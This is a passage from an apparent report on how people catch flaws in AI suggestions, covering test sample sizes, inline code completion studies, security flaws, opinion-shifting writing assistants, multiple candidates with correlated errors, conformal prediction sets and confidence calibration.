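With 40 suggestions per person and a flaw rate of 5%, each person sees two flawed suggestions. If r is 0.2, the test needs 170 × 1.2 ÷ 2, or 102 people per interface. At a flaw rate of 25%, each person sees ten, and the test needs 48 people per interface. The table adds two longer tests and the total reviewing time per interface, assuming 30 seconds per suggestion.

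| Flaw rate | Suggestions per person | Flaws per person | People per interface | Total reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 48 | 16 hours |
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 102 | 34 hours |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 48 | 80 hours |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 102 | 170 hours |

The test that takes the least reviewing time has the least realistic flaw rate. Showing each person 200 suggestions keeps the flaw rate at 5% without requiring more people and gives habits time to form, but it makes the total reviewing time five times as long. Longer sessions also can't reduce the number of people needed below 170 × 0.2, or 34 per interface, however many flaws each person sees, because a few individuals can't represent all users.

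These numbers are for the catch rate alone. To show that d′ has also risen, a tester will often need more people, because the false rejection rate has its own uncertainty. The formula also ignores differences between flaws. If all 102 people see the same two seeded flaws, the test measures how well the interface exposes those two, and another pair might give a different result. It is better to prepare several dozen flaws, give each person a random selection, and use a statistical model that allows for differences between flaws as well as between people.

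## Showing one suggestion at the cursor

An inline suggestion is a single proposal that appears at the cursor, often in grey. The user accepts it with one key, usually Tab, or rejects it by continuing to type. Programmers know the design mainly from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and email programs use it to finish sentences. Users don't have to read a suggestion before accepting or rejecting it, so how likely they are to check it depends on details such as timing, length and display.

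### From a pause in typing to accepted code

Most tools offer a suggestion when the programmer pauses while typing, but a tool can also wait until the programmer presses a shortcut. Someone who asks for a suggestion is probably ready to read it, but *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) warns that having to ask can break a programmer's concentration and works well only if they know what the tool is good at. An automatic suggestion often reaches someone who is thinking about something else and ignores it. If that suggestion is flawed, ignoring it counts as catching the flaw, so a good catch rate for an inline design may partly reflect suggestions that nobody read.

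The delay before a suggestion appears affects how many go unread. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) followed nine developers for two months. The developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions when these appeared after every keystroke, 15.4% with a fixed delay of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, depending on the day, and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to their behaviour. Rejections within 0.3 seconds, too fast for reading, fell from 8.3% of suggestions to 1.1% and then 0.3%. These rejections explain little of the rise in acceptance, since excluding them from the first phase raises its acceptance rate only to 5.3%. A tool that makes a suggestion at every keystroke may also offer much the same completion several times before the developer accepts it once, which would lower its acceptance rate. The phases ran one after another without random assignment, so other changes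 could have contributed.

The adaptive version shortened the delay for developers who had accepted many suggestions in the past minute. While they were writing new code, the delay ranged from 1.4 seconds for someone who had accepted nothing to 0.8 seconds for someone who had accepted everything. This makes sense if frequent acceptance means the suggestions are good, but a developer who accepts everything unread would also get suggestions soonest and have the least time to form their own idea of the next line. Al Awad and colleagues did not measure whether developers caught flaws.

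The length of a suggestion affects how programmers check it. A single line is quick to read, but they often can't judge it without seeing more of the code. In an example from *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), Copilot proposed a piece of code line by line, and one line called a function that did not exist yet. A programmer may then accept several lines and judge them together later. A twenty-line suggestion avoids this problem, but it takes longer to read and makes a wrong character harder to spot.

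Grey text marks a suggestion as provisional, but it lacks the colours that editors use to distinguish parts of the code, so some programmers accept a suggestion just to see it in colour. Speed also matters when code appears gradually. Participants in *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), a study of how people read code as it appears, said very fast output was impossible to follow. Slow output bored them, and some switched to another tab.

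Copilot now proposes changes elsewhere in the code as well as showing grey text at the cursor. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft, lists seven ways of displaying these changes, including deletions, replaced words and a side-by-side view of old and new code. Grey text only adds code, so the programmer can concentrate on the new lines. The programmer has to compare both versions when checking a replacement, because it may also remove something that was correct, such as a safety condition.

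One response from Copilot's model can now contain several edits. When the programmer accepts the first, the editor shows the next from its memory almost immediately, so they can move through the series by pressing Tab repeatedly. This helps when renaming a variable in ten places, but it lets a mistaken edit spread with a few keystrokes. The editor waits 200 milliseconds before it shows a stored suggestion. Microsoft kept this pause after a randomised experiment in which removing it made no significant difference to how many suggestions users accepted or dismissed, though the results were very uncertain and compatible with anything from 11% fewer dismissals to 40% more.

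Two other experiments on Copilot users gave clearer results. Copilot displays the start of a long suggestion while the model is still producing the rest. When Microsoft turned this off, users accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions, partly because they saw 6.5% fewer. Microsoft argues that gradual display lets developers inspect a suggestion piece by piece, but it might also encourage them to accept code before reading the end. The other experiment stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in a different display. Explicit dismissals fell by 22.4%, and acceptance did not change significantly. Stopping the reappearances probably also helps users avoid flawed code, because each one gives them another chance to accept the same flaw.

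None of these experiments measured the catch rate. Microsoft judged the changes in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* by speed, by how many suggestions people accepted, dismissed or ignored, and by how many accepted characters remained after 30 seconds and after five minutes. Flawed code raises the five-minute figure if nobody notices the flaw in that time.

### What programmers do before and after pressing Tab

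In 2022, Mozannar and colleagues recorded 21 programmers using Copilot on tasks of about 20 minutes. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched the recording and labelled every stretch between two events with one of 12 activities, such as checking a suggestion, writing new code or looking up documentation. The programmers saw 1,024 suggestions and accepted 34% of them. (The 2024 paper, which reuses data from the 21 programmers, counts 1,096 suggestions.)

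Checking suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, and everything related to Copilot took about half. The programmers did some of this checking after they had accepted a suggestion. They labelled 63 stretches as deferring thought, meaning they accepted a suggestion without fully checking it and planned to look at it later. In 53% of these cases they checked it immediately afterwards. They edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Length does not explain this, since deferred suggestions were not significantly longer than the others (76 characters on average, compared with 69).

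Accepting a suggestion first can be a sensible way to check it, because the editor then colours the syntax and the programmer can run the code. But accepted code also looks like the programmer's own work. Someone who gets distracted before checking it may never return to it, because nothing on the screen marks it as unchecked. An editor could leave accepted code marked until the programmer has edited, run or confirmed it. A tester should count the flaws in the finished program as well as those accepted with Tab, or they will miss the flaws that people catch late.

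The chance of acceptance depended heavily on what the programmer was doing. It was 70% when they were checking the suggestion, 20% when they were thinking about what to write next and 16% when they were writing a prompt, usually a comment telling Copilot what they wanted. Mozannar and colleagues later trained a model to predict acceptance from the editor's records and tested it on programmers whose data it had not seen. Without the activity labels, it was right 61.9% of the time, which is worse than the roughly 66% it would have achieved by always predicting rejection. With the labels, it was right 83.6% of the time. Some of this improvement may reflect how the labels were assigned and defined, because programmers chose them after they knew what they had done, and "deferring thought" by definition involves accepting. Still, an editor that could tell when someone was writing a prompt could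 hold its suggestions back until they had finished.

### Seeded flaws in a programming class

The study of 21 programmers did not record which suggestions were flawed. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted flawed suggestions themselves. They gave 55 students in a second programming course an hour to solve a Java problem in an editor that suggested one line at a time. Occasionally, the editor suggested a line that did not fit what the student was trying to do, such as one that decreased a counter that should have increased. Students did not know in advance that this would happen. They failed the check if they accepted the line, or typed it by hand, and did not immediately change or delete it.

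Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab failed more of the checks, with a correlation of 0.73 (0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings of students match exactly). Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because a student can only fail a check by accepting a suggestion. If students never read the suggestions but differed in how often they pressed Tab, one who accepted 20% would fail about 20% of the checks, and one who accepted 80% would fail about 80%. The correlation would be close to 1 even though none of them could tell a sound suggestion from a flawed one. In signal detection terms, 0.73 may largely reflect how willing students were to accept suggestions (c) rather than how well they could recognise flaws (d′). Comparing each student's acceptance rate for seeded flaws with their rate for the other suggestions would be more useful.

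Students who took longer to respond to suggestions failed somewhat fewer checks, though with 55 students the correlation (−0.26) was just short of the usual standard of significance. This result is less circular but harder to interpret. Students took an average of 12.2 seconds to respond to a single line, and they may have been looking elsewhere for some of that time. Slower students also used Tab less (a correlation of −0.47), which gave them fewer opportunities to fail.

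Failing the checks was only weakly correlated with the number of tests the final program passed (−0.17), perhaps because some students accepted a flaw and fixed it when a test failed. The scoring also missed some errors, because it counted any immediate change to an accepted seeded flaw as a pass, even if the error was still there. Students often made immediate changes to the suggestions they accepted. On average, they did so 17.7 times and left an accepted suggestion alone 18.4 times.

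### Security flaws in accepted code

Running a program will usually reveal a counter that goes the wrong way, but it may not reveal a security flaw, because insecure code can do everything the programmer wanted. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, five programming tasks that involved security. Of these people, 33 could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 worked without it.

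| Task | Secure solutions with assistant | Secure solutions without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, yet they were more likely to believe that their code was secure. On the database task, 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of those without it left the program open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary input field. On the message-signing task, one participant added a missing import to the assistant's code, wrote tests and submitted the code when they passed, although it was insecure.

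The groups were small, and 7% of the group without the assistant was one person. When Perry and colleagues analysed all the tasks together and accounted for experience, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The experiment shows how people handle code that works but is insecure. It is only indirect evidence about inline suggestions, because people copied and pasted code from an assistant in a separate window.

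Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Lost at C* (2022), 58 students wrote a linked list in C, and the assistant increased critical security bugs by at most 10%. A 2024 experiment by Asare and colleagues, with 25 participants, found that Copilot improved security only on the more complex problem. The models have also changed. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure Copilot suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. This means that people see fewer flaws, but not that they catch a larger share of them.

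Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional Java developers do one task with Copilot, including its inline suggestions and chat, and another without any AI. The tasks involved setting up an encrypted connection and getting permission to read a user's Gmail inbox. Copilot helped developers produce working code but did not make it significantly more secure. Nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without Copilot, so it would be wrong to blame Copilot for all the flaws in the code written with it. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet only two mentioned it in their prompts, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure.

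Interviews and coding sessions with 15 professional engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) suggest one reason. With an assistant, engineers thought about security less while writing code and more while reviewing it. An inline suggestion that the programmer accepts in three seconds leaves little time for review. General reminders are unlikely to be enough, since the developers in Mousavi and colleagues' study already knew that security mattered. A warning beside a specific risk, such as a database query that includes unchecked user input, would give programmers something to look for.

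### Suggestions that shift opinions

Inline writing suggestions can cause harm even if every sentence is acceptable. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that those who used an assistant that favoured one side were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph supporting that side, and significantly more likely to report the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

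The catch rate is a poor measure of this effect, because there may be no single flawed suggestion to catch. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026), another study with an opinionated assistant, accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant offered ideas from only one side. Such a writer would look careful and selective in a log. A one-sided assistant can also be hard to notice. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people who wrote film reviews with a biased tool did not notice the bias if they already shared its opinion. One thought the suggestions were negative because the system knew the film was bad.

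*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, confirmed in two experiments with 2,582 people that participants' attitudes moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete tool. This happened even when people ignored the suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American reported that most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views, and that warnings before or after the task did not help.

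Shorter suggestions may do less harm. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of word-by-word suggestions and gender bias, cites earlier evidence that longer ones influence the opinions people express more. But people may accept AI text even when they know it distorts how they come across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI, and other people read them. AI help made the writers seem more opinionated, among other distortions. Writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about them. When the researchers trained models to reduce the distortions, writers accepted the results less often.

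### When a suggestion is worth showing

A designer can also reduce the number of flaws people accept by showing fewer suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues derive a rule for this by comparing the time a programmer needs with and without a suggestion. Let W be the time it takes to write the code by hand, V the time to check the suggestion, D the delay while the programmer waits for it, and E the time to edit it after acceptance. If a is the chance that the programmer accepts, then

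time without the suggestion = W

time with the suggestion = V + D + a × E + (1 − a) × W

This assumes that writing the code takes as long after a rejection as it would have without any suggestion. The suggestion saves time when the second line is smaller than the first. Subtracting W from both and rearranging gives

a > (V + D) ÷ (W − E)

provided that W is larger than E. The delay counts only if the programmer is actually waiting, because someone who keeps typing loses nothing. With 6 seconds to check, no delay, 30 seconds to write the code and 10 to edit the suggestion, the threshold is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3. A suggestion that the programmer has a 20% chance of accepting would waste their time on average.

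The rule leaves out the time spent later repairing accepted flaws, but this is easy to add. Suppose that 2% of all suggestions shown introduce a flaw into the program, and each flaw takes 300 seconds to repair. That adds an expected 6 seconds to every suggestion shown, and the threshold doubles to (6 + 6) ÷ 20, or 0.6. If instead 2% of *accepted* suggestions are flawed, the 6 seconds apply only after acceptance, so they are added to the editing time. The threshold is then 6 ÷ (30 − 10 − 6), or about 0.43. The first threshold is higher because it assumes more flaws. If programmers accept 60% of suggestions, 2% of all suggestions is 3.3% of the accepted ones.

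The extension matters most when people check carelessly. If programmers glance at suggestions for one second instead of six, the original threshold falls to 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05, and the tool should show almost everything. But quick glances let more flaws through. If 5% of accepted suggestions are then flawed and each repair takes 300 seconds, the expected repair time is 15 seconds per accepted suggestion, and the threshold rises to 1 ÷ (20 − 15), or 0.2. If each repair takes 400 seconds, the expected repair time equals the 20-second saving, so no suggestion is worth showing, however likely the programmer is to accept it. The flaw rate should include only flaws that programmers would not have introduced themselves.

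In practice, most of these numbers are unknown. Mozannar and colleagues could hardly predict how long a programmer would spend checking a given suggestion, so they built a filter that uses only the predicted chance of acceptance. On past data from 535 Copilot users, it could have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. GitHub has since added a simple version to Copilot. JetBrains, which makes code editors, uses similar filters. Its paper *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) estimates that it could drop about two thirds of its completions without much effect on users. That estimate may be too optimistic, because a programmer can learn something from a suggestion and still reject it.

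Such a filter saves time but does little to protect against flawed code. It hides suggestions that programmers would probably have rejected anyway, but still shows flawed ones that look right. A completion with "less than" in place of "less than or equal to" would probably get through, because it looks almost the same as the correct line. To catch that error, the tool would need to estimate separately whether the code is correct, for example by running a test before showing the suggestion.

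## Showing several candidates

The main argument for showing several candidates, or alternative outputs for the same request, is that comparing them can help people notice mistakes. A programmer who overlooks a wrong comparison operator in one completion may notice it when a second completion beside it has the right one. This works only if the second completion doesn't contain the same mistake and the programmer can tell which is right.

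An interface can get its candidates in four ways. It can query one model several times with the same question and show the answers. It can put a second opinion, from another model or a person, beside the main AI's suggestion. It can show a panel of several AI advisers, each with its own recommendation. Or it can show a conformal prediction set, which is a list from a single model that is long enough to contain the right answer at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time. A long prediction set is a warning that something may be wrong. In the other three designs, the warning is disagreement, which is less useful the more often the candidates are wrong together.

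### Shared errors

Suppose three candidates each answer yes-or-no questions, so wrong answers always match, and each candidate is wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2³). They therefore agree on 52% of questions, and their shared answer is wrong in about 1.5% of those cases (0.8 ÷ 52).

Now suppose that all three fail together on 10% of questions. Each candidate is still wrong 20% of the time overall, so it must also be wrong on one in nine of the remaining questions. If those other errors are independent, then

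all three right = 0.9 × (8/9)³ = 63.2%

all three wrong = 10% + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%

A unanimous answer is now wrong in 10.1 ÷ 73.3, or about 14%, of cases.

| | Independent errors | All fail together on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidates agree | 52% of questions | 73% of questions |
| Unanimous answer of three is wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |
| Unanimous answer of two is wrong | 5.9% | 13.5% |
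| Flaws in the first candidate that a disagreement among three reveals | 96% | 49% |

A third candidate makes agreement a much more reliable sign that an answer is correct if the candidates' errors are independent, but it adds nothing if all three are wrong on the same difficult questions.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, users will see fewer flaws, but agreement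 between models may therefore become a weaker check on the flaws that remain.

These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they don't show how common those cases are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a later benchmark, reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A screen showing all 15 answers would therefore almost always include the right one, but on about 14% of questions a wrong answer would have more votes.

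Asking one model repeatedly is unlikely to produce errors that are more independent than those from several models. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Wu and colleagues that a single model's outputs vary little and that changing its settings, including randomness, does not solve the problem.

### How people respond to disagreement

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, tested repeated answers with 252 people. They first compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers from September 2023 and found that the most common difference was in wording alone. Reading two such answers takes extra time and doesn't help a user tell whether either is right. The experiment therefore also used passages that contradicted each other.

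Participants answered the question "Which country in Europe has the most Nobel Laureates in science?" and then read one, two or three AI-generated passages. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Participants could not look anything up. They then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's ability.

Conflicting passages lowered these ratings, whether people read two passages or three. They also raised comprehension among people who read two, but had no significant effect on it among those who read three. The comprehension result is fragile because the benefit appeared only when the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as the share of passages that were correct. Without that adjustment, average scores were about the same with consistent and conflicting passages. The study used a single question, chosen because few people knew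 the answer, so the results may not apply to subjects that people know well. People did worse on the main question when a wrong passage came first, possibly because it anchored them.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels on many more questions. In the main experiment, 260 people each made 50 predictions on one of three topics: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. Each adviser was a small statistical model that was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanation that came with its advice.

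People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the topics. On income, they averaged 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On dating, the typical participant scored 68% with three and 64% with one. Accuracy on reoffending did not differ significantly. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any topic.

People followed the advice much more often when the advisers agreed. When all three advisers contradicted a participant's first answer on income, the participant switched 84% of the time, compared with 44% when only two did. The table shows how often people rejected the majority in both experiments when there were three candidates. The first column of percentages is the catch rate among people who had started with the right answer, and the second is the false rejection rate among those who had started with a wrong one.

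| Experiment | Three candidates | Rejected a wrong majority | Rejected a right majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | all agreed | 11% | 8% |
| | one differed | 31% | 29% |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, income | all agreed | 21% | 10% |
| | one differed | 60% | 54% |
| Reoffending | all agreed | 42% | 46% |
| | one differed | 75% | 69% |
| Dating | all agreed | 32% | 41% |
| | one differed | 65% | 63% |

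When one candidate differed, the catch rate was 20 to 39 percentage points higher, but the false rejection rate was also 21 to 44 points higher. Disagreement made people more likely to keep their own answer, whether or not it was right. Each of Lee and colleagues' figures is based on only 9 to 38 people. In the panel experiment, the cases on which the advisers disagreed may also have been harder.

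Three advisers probably helped because unanimous advice was right more often than divided advice, and people followed it more often. Agreement helped them choose which recommendations to follow, even though it didn't help them recognise a wrong majority. The benefit would shrink with language models that make the same mistakes, because people would also follow their unanimous wrong advice.

A single dissenting adviser among five also made people more independent. On the reoffending task, they switched to the majority answer 67% of the time when all five advisers agreed and 38% when four did. When the panel split three to two, participants became less confident and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from conflicting opinions. Shared errors may also have contributed, since all five advisers had learned from the same 500 cases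 and the last two advisers may have added little information. In a follow-up with 88 more people, giving the advisers names, photographs and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

### Second opinions

A second opinion is easier to provide than a panel, but it has the same drawback. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. In the first of three experiments, with 428 participants, some people also saw another person's judgement of every review. This reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance, and accuracy did not change significantly.

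Where the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, people accepted about 12 percentage points fewer of its wrong answers and rejected about 6 points more of its right ones. With those numbers, second opinions improve accuracy only if

12 × p > 6 × (1 − p)

where p is the share of the AI's suggestions that are flawed. The two sides are equal when p is about one third. If the programmer with 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them flawed, responded in the same way, they would catch 6 more flaws and reject about 57 more sound suggestions.

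The participants hardly had time to weigh the two opinions against the text. The median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review of almost 300 words. Many probably used disagreement between the opinions as a shortcut instead of reading closely, so people who study each case may make better use of a second opinion.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, some participants read that the second opinion came from another AI. This label made no significant difference, but the opinions were still the same human judgements. A real second model might be less useful if it shares the first one's errors.

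In the third experiment, with 336 people, a second opinion appeared only when participants asked for it. Just over a third of those who had the option ever used it. They asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, though the difference was not quite significant. Among everyone with the option, underreliance still rose and overreliance did not fall significantly.

The results looked better for the 31 people who had asked for opinions that mostly agreed with the AI. They accepted 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 61% among similar people without the option, and underreliance did not rise significantly. Lu and colleagues matched the two groups on characteristics such as age and education, but the people who chose to ask may still have been more careful. The result is a good reason to test a "show another answer" button, but not enough to assume that it will work.

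### Prediction sets

A conformal prediction set shows one candidate when the model strongly favours a single answer and several when it does not. To build one, a designer needs a model that gives a probability to each option on a fixed list, such as possible diagnoses. The steps below follow the basic method described in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024).

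1. Choose how often the set must contain the right answer, for example 90% of the time. This is the coverage.
2. Collect cases with known answers that played no part in training the model, for example 99 of them. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × coverage, rounded up, where n is the number of cases. Here that is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.85.
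4. For each new case, show every option whose own score is no higher than this threshold. Here that means every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives eczema a probability of 92% for a new patient, the set contains only eczema. If it gives eczema 45%, psoriasis 30%, ringworm 20% and a rare condition 5%, the set contains the first three.

The method's 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 earlier ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. But the guarantee is an average over all cases, so the set could contain the right answer for 97% of cases of common conditions and a much smaller share of rare ones. The guarantee can also fail when new cases differ from the old ones, for example because a clinic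 has changed its camera. The method doesn't directly apply to code completion, because there is no fixed list of possible programs.

Cresswell and colleagues compared conformal sets with fixed lists of three options and with no AI. They recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming objects in briefly shown photographs, identifying emotions in Reddit comments and classifying names in sentences. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists.

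Part of the benefit came from showing fewer candidates. The conformal sets for emotions had an average of 2.49 options, and people were most accurate when a set had only one. When the researchers lengthened the sets to an average of 2.77 options, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Even with the shorter sets, accuracy was far below 91.8%, the share of cases in which the set included the right emotion. The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it. The same was true for classifying names, but not for photographs.

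Another experiment had mixed results. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each from a list of 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw either no predictions, the model's top prediction, its top ten or a conformal set. They could always search for a label that was not shown. Some photographs were heavily distorted, for example with blur or artificial frost.

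On easy distorted photographs, people were right 79.5% of the time with a conformal set, 85.7% with ten predictions and 89.6% with one. On hard distorted photographs, they did better with sets than with the other two AI displays. The sets were also very long, averaging 30 labels for the photographs with shorter sets and 91 for those with longer ones.

| Display | Right label shown, shorter sets | People correct, shorter sets | Right label shown, longer sets | People correct, longer sets |
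|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top prediction | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

For photographs with longer sets, people did about as well without any predictions as with a set of 91 labels. They did far worse with ten predictions, which usually left out the right label. Each column covers only ten photographs, so the exact differences may not hold for other photographs.

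People don't always choose the right answer when it is in the set they are shown. When participants mislabelled an undistorted photograph, the right label had been among the suggestions 60% of the time for those shown conformal sets and 80% of the time for those shown ten predictions. A long list may therefore keep the model's coverage high without preventing users' mistakes.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), prediction sets usually made people more accurate, but they helped less with cases from groups on which the model performed worse. Sets that aimed for the same coverage in every group increased this disparity, and for some groups people did worse than without AI. Designers should therefore compare both people's accuracy and the sets' coverage across groups.

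### When every candidate is wrong

Showing several candidates can expose a flaw when at least one of them is right on the disputed point and the user can check the difference. If they all contain the flaw, the user can only choose among wrong answers. For example, three database queries may differ in length and style but all include unchecked user input, so a programmer who carefully picks the neatest still accepts the security flaw. Even when one candidate is right, people may choose for poor reasons. Some participants in the Nobel experiment picked the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, although those qualities had nothing to do with how many laureates each country had.

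A "none of these" option may not make people more accurate. The nearest evidence is an image-labelling experiment with 2,751 people, reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023). One version of the interface allowed only labels from the prediction set, while the other encouraged people to choose from the set but let them pick any other label. People were more accurate when they had to stay within the set.

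Letting people choose an answer outside the suggested set can make them less accurate overall. Suppose the set contains the right answer in 95 of 100 cases. Going outside it can help only in the other 5. If people do so in half of those and then find the right answer half the time, they gain 1.25 correct answers. But if they also go outside the set in 3% of the cases where they would have chosen the right answer from it, they lose about 2.85.

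The result depends on how often the set contains the right answer. Three language model answers come with no guarantee of how often one of them is right, and if all three are wrong on 10% of questions, looking outside the set can help in twice as many cases. The experiment also counted only the correct label as a good answer. At work, someone who rejects every candidate may ask a colleague or write the code by hand, and avoiding a harmful flaw can be worth that effort.

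Requiring people to choose from the set can also cause errors that average accuracy doesn't reveal. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm as a person getting a case wrong with the system that they would have got right alone. This always happens when the set omits the correct answer and the person would have given it. The paper offers a method for keeping the rate of such cases below a chosen limit, but in its tests on human predictions, reducing harm could lower average accuracy. A hospital might accept that trade-off if doctors must be able to enter a diagnosis that the system missed.

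Letting people reject every candidate doesn't guarantee that they will do so when they should. Zhang and colleagues' participants could always search for another label, yet when shown a list of ten mostly wrong ones, they were less accurate than people without AI. A tester should therefore include requests in which every candidate is flawed and measure how often users reject them all. The tester should separately measure how often users choose a sound candidate when there is one. The candidates should also appear in random order, since a wrong answer may do more harm in first place than further down.

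For code, the interface can also make differences between candidates easier to check. If two completions differ only in whether they use "less than" or "less than or equal to", an editor could mark the operator and run both versions on a value exactly at the limit. The programmer would see that one version accepts the value and the other rejects it, and would only have to decide which is correct. If both versions use the same wrong operator, their results will match, and only a test with a known correct result will reveal the error.

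## Showing how confident the system is

A confidence display uses a number, a phrase or a highlight to show how likely an output is to be right. Without one, people decide whether to check a suggestion largely from their general impression of the system. A display can replace that impression with an estimate for the specific suggestion, if the estimate is reasonably accurate.

### Calibration and discrimination

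Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a system displays "90%" beside 200 answers and 180 of them are right, it is well calibrated. Discrimination is how well the stated confidence separates wrong answers from right ones, which requires lower confidence on the wrong ones. A system that is right 90% of the time and always displays "90%" is perfectly calibrated, but its display doesn't help users find the 10% of answers that are wrong.

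Suppose the programmer with 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them flawed, could have one of three displays. The system can identify a group of 100 suggestions that contains 30 of the flawed ones. The other 900 contain the remaining 20.

| Display | Shown on the 100 | Shown on the 900 | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Varied | 70% | 98% | 0 | 0.76 |
| Varied, but 30 points too low | 40% | 68% | 0.30 | 0.76 |

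The calibration error sorts outputs into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of outputs in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

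With the constant display, the programmer has no reason to check one suggestion rather than another. At 30 seconds per check, rechecking everything takes ten minutes per flaw found. With the varied display, they can check only the 100 doubtful suggestions and find 30 flaws, at 100 seconds each. Finding the 20 flaws among the rest would take over 22 minutes each. The display that is 30 points too low sorts the suggestions equally well, but a programmer who took it literally would expect about 350 flaws and waste hours looking for them.

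Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. A designer can group past outputs by displayed confidence, calculate the share of each group that was right, and display that share from then on. This would change the 40% in the third display to 70%, but it can't make the constant display vary, so it makes sense to measure discrimination first.

### What models know and what users think they know

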